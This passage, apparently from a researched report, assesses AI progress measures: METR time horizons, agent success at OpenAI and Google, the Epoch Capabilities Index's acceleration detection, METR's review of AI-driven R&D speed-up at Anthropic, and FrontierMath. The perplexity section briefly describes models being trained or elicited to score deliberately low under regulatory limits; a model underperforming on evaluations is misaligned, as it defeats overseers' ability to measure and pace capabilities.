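The best models of early 2024 had horizons of around 4 minutes, so the trend since 2024 begins on the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. This is probably part of why the fastest doubling time, 89 days, is so short.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's chart, so the chart seems to track ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with length on tasks longer than those METR has tested.

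The human times also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

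These checks all reuse METR's results, and few comparable results exist. In Costa's collection of evidence on AI progress, 52 of the 71 quantitative findings (73%) come from METR's version 1.1, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52. Costa selected the findings for a particular analysis, so the share across the whole field could differ considerably. Costa also found only seven models with both a time horizon and a public estimate of training compute, too few to reliably predict one from the other.

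### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do on the companies' own research work. In a September report, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A follow-up on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), gave success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these estimates for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

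| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails about two-thirds of day-long tasks falls short of an intern who can be trusted with several days' work, although the September claim was only that agents could do such tasks. Results also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

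In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that forecasts based on the METR chart are badly wrong. METR had no reliable horizons for the newest models, so Naam used other people's estimates, derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of benchmark results. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. By the same comparison, the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long. Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

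Naam estimated a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. By those ratios, agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The result depends a good deal on the choice of 80%. Both the 50% and 80% horizons can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's success rates by treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, their geometric midpoints, and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but the 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. So agents at OpenAI quickly got better at long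 tasks they had usually failed, but became hardly any more reliable on short ones. Naam is right that reliability grew slowly, but wrong if he takes this to mean that growth was slow in general.

There is still a gap at a 50% success rate, though it is smaller. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February was about 14 times the 50 minutes estimated for OpenAI's work in March. Given the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, the ratio could be as low as 6 or as high as 78. The models came from different companies, but they were close rivals.

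One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. If so, the ratios of 33 and 41 would be less reliable, but the comparison with Opus 4.6 would be much less affected because METR measured that model's horizon directly.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't substitute for them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

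The last is that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any length. If exactly a fifth were, the rough curve for October would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes on the remaining tasks, instead of 16. That correction, a factor of about 2.8, is large but far smaller than a factor of 33.

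A more serious difficulty is that the delegated tasks change over time. OpenAI's task mix changed between March and October, as The Rundown AI notes, so the improvement could come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. The change could also hide progress, because a model can improve a great deal while its success rate stays flat if its tasks keep getting harder. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. The main advantage of METR's tasks here is that they stay the same from one model to the next within each version.

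The hours may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a task, while the work at OpenAI is done by researchers who know their own code. A job that takes one of those researchers two hours might take a newcomer all day. If so, an agent that completes it in half of its attempts would have a much longer horizon on METR's scale than on OpenAI's.

These objections weaken Naam's ratios but not his main conclusion. OpenAI found that its models did worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) also found a large gap when it tested agents on 108 tasks that involve operating ordinary computer programs. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than about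 two and three-quarter hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

METR's November update included tasks that depend more on a researcher's judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR did rate recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

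### Lead times

A horizon is measured in time, but it can still give a halfway date. The score on two-hour tasks reaches 50% on the day the best published 50% horizon reaches two hours. The halfway date for one-hour tasks was April 2025, when METR published o3's horizon. For tasks of two to four hours, it fell between August 2025, with GPT-5, and December 2025, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5. The first-rise date for both lengths is March 2025, when METR published the chart, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve already showed a success rate above 10% on such tasks.

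| Capability shift | Date range | Task length | Lead from first rise | Lead from halfway date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers hand whole tasks to agents | May 2025 to February 2026 | One hour | 2 to 11 | 1 to 10 |
| Agents at OpenAI finish nearly half of tasks this long | October 2026 | Two to four hours | 19 | 10 to 14 |

Both leads, given in months, are positive. The one-hour length in the first row is a judgement based on most SWE-bench Verified tasks being shorter than that, and a longer one would shrink or remove the lead. The second row is the better test because it compares tasks of the same nominal length inside and outside the benchmark. The horizon gave about a year's notice of what agents would do at OpenAI, but only to readers who took "two hours" as a sign of what was coming rather than a description of what agents could already do at work.

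The same delay can soon be tested again. The published horizon passed four hours in December 2025 and eight hours in February 2026. If real work still lags the horizon by 10 to 14 months, agents at OpenAI should be finishing half of their four-to-eight-hour tasks by about April 2027, up from 35% in October 2026.

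## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the detection of faster progress

METR's chart went six months without a new measurement because its tasks had become too easy for the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each AI model, and Epoch AI adds new benchmarks as older ones saturate, so the index doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Epoch also hopes to use the method behind the index to detect faster progress. If AI systems began to speed up AI research, capability scores should start to rise faster, and Epoch argues that noticing this early would give the world more time to respond.

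### One scale for many benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, who used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve from educational testing again, but each model has the same C on every benchmark. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise over time.

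A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08. A model needs to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

An invented example with two tests and three models shows how the index compares models that have never taken the same test.

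| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | Not taken | 50% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and set model A's capability at 130. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, so the easy test, on which A scored 50%, has a difficulty of 130. B's score of 88% on that test has log-odds of about 2, so 0.1 × (B − 130) = 2 and B's capability is 150. B's score of 12% on the hard test has log-odds of about −2, so that test's difficulty is 20 points above B's capability, at 170. C scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 170. C is therefore 40 points ahead of A, and the two can be compared only because B took both tests.

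The answer depends heavily on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 0.05, B's score of 12% would put that test 40 points above B, and C would be at 190. Four scores are too few to estimate the slopes, so the real index needs many models that have each taken several tests. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

Benchmark scores don't determine the index's zero point or the size of its unit. This is because the predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

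### What the index inherits from its benchmarks

When every leading model scores near 100% on the easy test, the hard test still separates them, and Epoch can add a harder one before models saturate the hard test too. The index therefore has no maximum, but it can keep measuring progress only if people keep building harder tests. Measurements at the top are the least certain because few models do well on the newest tests, and Epoch thinks its method probably overestimates the difficulty of those tests. In the example above, if B had scored 8% on the hard test instead of 12%, C's estimated capability would have been about 174 instead of 170.

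The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys, models tuned to the tests, and a bias towards subjects like mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, companies may also publish only their best results, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even if no model's answers changed.

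A single score also doesn't show specialisation. In the 2025 paper, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall score predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Still, most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Across 17 of them, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73.

### Simulating an alarm

To test whether the method could detect faster progress, the researchers simulated benchmark scores from a world in which the rate of improvement suddenly doubled. They estimated the models' capabilities as usual, fitted a line with one bend to those of the best models, and counted a speed-up as detected if the ratio of the slopes after and before the bend passed a threshold. With moderate noise, and with every model improving faster, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than anything else.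 Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also produced many false alarms. In simulations with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If progress had a one in ten chance of doubling in each period and the method never missed a doubling, 100 periods would produce on average 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and considering it alongside other evidence.

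### The speed-up of 2024

In the real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. The researchers had set the threshold for detecting an acceleration at 2, so the method would not have detected one, even with data up to November 2025. A second analysis by Epoch AI, on the scale of the published index, put the bend at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. These ranges are wide because only 17 models set a record in the four years the analysis covered.

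Epoch published the paper in December 2025, and the second analysis includes a model released on 17 December. The public therefore learned of the speed-up about 20 months after the estimated bend, compared with two or three months in the simulations. Much of the delay arose because nobody was running the method in 2024, but even if someone had been, there would have been little evidence of a speed-up. The record rose only from 126.6 to 130 between February and June 2024, while Epoch's uncertainty interval for GPT-4o ran from 118 to 131.

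The speed-up may also have started later than April. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fit best on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. If scores jumped when reasoning models appeared, a continuous line with one bend would have to steepen before the jump to reach the higher scores, so it would date the speed-up too early. If the speed-up began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the public learned of it 15 months later.

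### The records of November 2026

Epoch AI used data from 1 September 2026 to fit a straight line through the scores of record-setting reasoning models, which had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extended to 12 November, the line gives a score of 168.0, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave it a score of 174, above the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

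A score of 174 is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of schedule, and at the top of the expected range. The record had risen from 162.5 in June, a rate of about 28 points a year, which is twice the earlier rate. But measuring up to the day of a big jump exaggerates the trend. Epoch AI reports that it also changed its statistical method on 4 November, and this could account for some of the gap. The new records are a reason to look for a speed-up, but there are too few of them to establish that one has happened.

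### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Stronger evidence came from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

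The main public evidence of faster progress is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without it the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

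Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its reasons for attributing the speed-up mostly to AI were redacted.

The published graph also allows a milder interpretation. A forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), suggests that Anthropic's scores jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The difference matters for forecasts because a faster rate keeps adding to capability and a single jump does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could be read as showing a jump and no change in the rate, but reports that including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, which counts against that reading.

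Epoch's public index showed no sign of this speed-up by the summer. On 9 June 2026, eight months after METR's starting date, the highest score on the index was only half a point above the earlier linear trend. One reason may be that OpenAI had set most of the records, so a change at Anthropic would barely have affected them. The two indices also contain different tests. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index has more programming and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's depends more on mathematics.

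METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, 13 months after the period of faster progress began. Anthropic had given an estimate of at least 1.5 times around the end of September, so the first public figure was also almost a year late. Also on 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

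### Whether a faster index means faster change in the world

The index has no maximum score, so it has no halfway date. The table instead gives lead times in months from April 2024, when progress is estimated to have sped up, and from December 2025, when the public could first read about the change.

| Capability shift | Date range | Lead from the bend | Lead from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | September 2024 to January 2025 | 5 to 9 | −15 to −11 |
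| Programmers hand whole tasks to agents | May 2025 to February 2026 | 13 to 22 | −7 to 2 |
| Programmers produce more code | August 2025 to April 2026 | 16 to 24 | −4 to 4 |

In hindsight, the index began rising faster in April, well before AI changed how programmers worked. But this acceleration was reported only after reasoning models had appeared, at about the same time as the changes in programming. Its apparent lead over reasoning models is also doubtful, because the jump in those models' scores may be the reason the acceleration is dated to April.

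The speed-up was also narrower than the index's name suggests. Epoch found it on three measures that consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. WeirdML showed no speed-up, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The index's faster rise was therefore a sign of faster change in programming, but it is weak evidence about work whose results are harder to check.

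A speed-up inside an AI company could eventually affect everything else, if better models help to build better models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's assessment, works out how much AI would have to help Anthropic's researchers to double the company's rate of progress. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the old growth, and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to contribute 1.5 times the old total instead of 0.5, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

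Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that it matters as much as their labour, so that

progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, speeding up progress two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times in their own work.

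That agreement offers limited reassurance, since the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The calculation is also sensitive to the first number. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and algorithms contributing half of the old growth, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. That would require only about three times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If Cotra's figure of ten is right, AI has already greatly changed research at Anthropic, but the index can't be used to tell how soon the effects would be felt elsewhere.

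### The objection that the scale has no units

Lizka's complaint that AI capability has no natural unit is especially serious for an index meant to detect acceleration, because a claim that the rate of progress has doubled compares gains at the top of the scale with gains lower down. If each point above 127 represented half as much capability as a point below it, the growth of 15.5 points a year since April 2024 would be equivalent to less than 8 of the lower points, and the speed-up would vanish.

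Epoch AI accepts that a score means nothing by itself, but holds that changes in slope are meaningful because a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The logistic formula gives this a mathematical basis, since the only changes to the scale that keep every predicted score the same are shifting it and stretching it evenly, and neither changes the ratio between two slopes. Halving the value of only the upper points would make the curves fit the scores worse or require a different formula.

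This reply is sound if the logistic curve is the right shape, but that is an assumption about tests. In the invented example, the distances also depend heavily on the slopes of the hardest tests, which Epoch has to estimate from the fewest good scores.

Growth in METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours, also sped up in 2024, by about 40% according to Epoch. This makes it less likely that the bend in the index is a quirk of Epoch's formula. But both measures rely on automatically scored tasks of the kind that companies train for, so they could share a bias. The objection that the index's units may be uneven does weaken statements such as "two years of progress in one", which depend on equal distances. The index can still work as an alarm, because a record far above the forecast range is a surprise in any units.

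### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity to measure AI against these limits, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

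Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, and the tester records the probability p that it gave to the one that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity avoids some of the index's problems because probability has a definite meaning, nobody has to write harder questions, and testers can rule out contamination by using text written after the model's training.

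Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's figures on the measure and offers to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The history of the index supports the first and last of these points. The index began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. These models improved through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer. Neither method necessarily makes a model better at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity could have missed much of the largest change in the index's record. A company close to a perplexity limit could use the same methods to keep making its models more capable.

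Companies now have a reason to make their models look good on benchmarks, but under a regulatory limit they would have a reason to make them look worse. For example, a company could train a model that predicts ordinary text badly but still does useful work. The Epoch index would have a similar problem if regulators used it to set limits, because a company could withhold its best results or put little effort into eliciting the model's full capabilities.

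## FrontierMath and the solving of open mathematical problems

The Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster from 2024, partly because models were improving so quickly at mathematics. Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to compare benchmark scores with real achievements, because solutions to open problems are public and dated. AI models solved many open problems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark for advanced mathematics, had existed since 2024, so we can check how much warning its scores gave.

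### Hard problems with answers a program can check

Epoch launched FrontierMath on 8 November 2024 with hundreds of problems, written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number or an algebraic expression. The answers are so large or complicated that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. One sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve each problem.

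Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The first three tiers had 300 problems, and Epoch added 50 more as Tier 4 in July 2025. At the 2024 launch, none of the six leading models Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems, although the best models already scored above 90% on MATH, an older test of competition problems.

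### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original problems and can see the solutions to all but about 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this arrangement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. OpenAI said o3 had scored about 25%, when the previous record was 2%. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* reports Epoch's assurance that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

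Epoch withheld some of the solutions from OpenAI. If OpenAI's models had benefited from access to the others, they should have done worse on the problems with withheld solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The withheld Tier 4 problems may have been easier, which could hide a small benefit from access.

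Scores from companies without access are better evidence than OpenAI's. On a corrected version of Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%, according to an OpenAI table that Vellum reproduces. Access can't explain the general rise, though it may have added a few points to OpenAI's scores.

### From 2% to 97.6%

| Date | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | |
| December 2024 | About 25% | |
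| July 2025 | | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | | 13% |
| November 2025 | 38% | 19% |
| December 2025 | 40.3% | |
| January 2026 | | 31% |
| March 2026 | 50% | 38% |
| May 2026 | | 48% |
| September 2026 | | 97.6% (corrected version) |

Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports that most leading models at first solved none of Tier 4's 48 private problems, and that the best, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved three (6.3%). In October GPT-5 Pro solved six, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The 48% in May came from *AI co-mathematician* (2026), an agent system that Epoch tested without limiting its computing budget. Four months later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* declared Tier 4 saturated, as the model had solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version.

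Differences in how the tests were run make the early scores hard to compare. OpenAI ran the December 2024 test of o3 itself. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI got 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, while Epoch got only 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better tools, more computing time or a different subset of the problems. The best score in Epoch's own tests took nine months to catch up with the one OpenAI had announced for o3. It was 24.8% in September 2025, for GPT-5, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes.

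The benchmark also had far more errors than Epoch first thought. A second review in 2024 found errors in about one problem in 20. In 2026, Epoch used AI to help check the whole set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

If models could get no credit on those 19 problems, the highest possible Tier 4 score before June was 62%, and GPT-5.2 Pro had reached half of that, 31%, in January 2026. This is an extreme assumption, because some of the faulty problems may still have given credit for a sensible answer. But part of the jump between May and September came from the corrections, and the old scores made models look further from mastering Tier 4 than they were.

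### The open problems that AI solved in 2026

The first famous result came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than n.

On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that he found it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that if a function moves every point of a space according to polynomial formulas, and scales volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can undo it.

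On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results across most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% fully solve the problem and another 27% solve special cases. Of all the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so the model got a result on roughly one in eleven. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single AI agent with a single prompt.

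On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. The human contribution was larger than in October. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

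### Lead times

On Tiers 1 to 3, the first-rise date is December 2024, with o3, and the halfway date is March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tier 4, the first-rise date is October 2025, and the halfway date falls between May 2026, when the record was 48%, and 3 September. The table gives the lead in months for each choice of event.

| Event taken as the shift | Tiers 1–3, from first rise | Tiers 1–3, from halfway date | Tier 4, from first rise | Tier 4, from halfway date |
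|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | 17 | 2 | 7 | −4 to 0 |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | 19 | 4 | 9 | −2 to 2 |
| OpenAI's 372 results (October) | 22 | 7 | 12 | 1 to 5 |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | 23 | 8 | 13 | 2 to 6 |

The October release is the best date for the shift because its 372 results from 4,000 attempts show that a model could solve open problems routinely. A single solved problem could be a lucky choice, and the work on the Riemann hypothesis depended partly on one mathematician's guidance. Relative to October, both sets of problems were leading indicators.

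If an earlier event counts as the shift, the lead shrinks, and the Tier 4 halfway date comes too late to be a warning. The shift may have come even earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that models were already solving open Erdős problems earlier in 2026, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. If those solutions count as the shift, the halfway date on Tiers 1 to 3 also gave little or no warning.

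Part of the reason is that companies could use their models on open problems before outsiders could test them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model had already helped to solve long-standing problems. The useful signal on Tier 4 was therefore the first rise in October 2025, at least seven months before any event in the table. At that point the best model had solved only six of the 48 problems, and acting on that result would have taken some confidence.

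### What people expected a high score to mean

In 2024 Epoch asked the Fields medalist Terence Tao to review some of the hardest problems. He expected that in the near term, without a real expert in the area, "basically the only way to solve them" would be to pair someone like a graduate student with AI and algebra software. Six weeks after Epoch published his comments, OpenAI announced o3's score of 25%. That score doesn't directly contradict Tao, because he had seen only research-level problems, which made up a small part of the benchmark. By March 2026, though, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved half of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 without a graduate student's help.

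Epoch was also too cautious about Tier 4. In a description of the tier quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, Epoch wrote that some problems might end up "remaining unsolved by AI for decades". Fourteen months after the tier's launch, GPT-6 Astra could solve all but at most one of the problems left in it.

Short-range forecasts did better. In October 2025, Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gave a 50% chance that the year-end record would be between 10% and 20%. The record was 19%. The market only forecast the score, though, which was easier than deciding what the score meant.

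Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves Breakthrough Performance in Science and Mathematics* quotes the FrontierMath website as saying that success on Tier 4 would be concrete evidence of the reasoning needed for scientific breakthroughs in highly technical fields. For mathematics, this turned out to be right. Anyone who read it as a forecast in late 2025, when the record was below 20%, would have expected breakthroughs to follow a much higher score, but the unit distance result came while the record was still below 50%.

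There were good reasons for doubt at the time. A correct final answer doesn't show that a model can write a proof. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, says models solved both with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another author thought models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. These are weaknesses in a test of research skill, although good researchers also find forgotten preprints.

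The scores were even less informative about new ideas. Every FrontierMath problem has an author who already knows the answer and has decided that the question is worth asking. In August 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wrote that AI's mathematical insights so far seemed, from what mathematicians said, to be of the kind people regularly have. Two months later some mathematicians were more impressed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative". They applied a trick that Sauer had used in his own work to two almost unrelated problems. Using the trick this way is creative by most standards, but it was already in the literature, and people had posed both problems.

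### Tests made of unsolved problems

Epoch responded to this weakness with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems chosen because they have a reasonable chance of needing a new idea. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them in March 2026, two months before the unit distance result. However well Epoch designs this benchmark, it cannot give early warning that models can solve open problems, because a model scores only by solving one.

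Such a test is still useful, because announcements are poor evidence of how capable a model is. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, and often don't reveal the cost or how much people helped. Their benchmark consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Each model works alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

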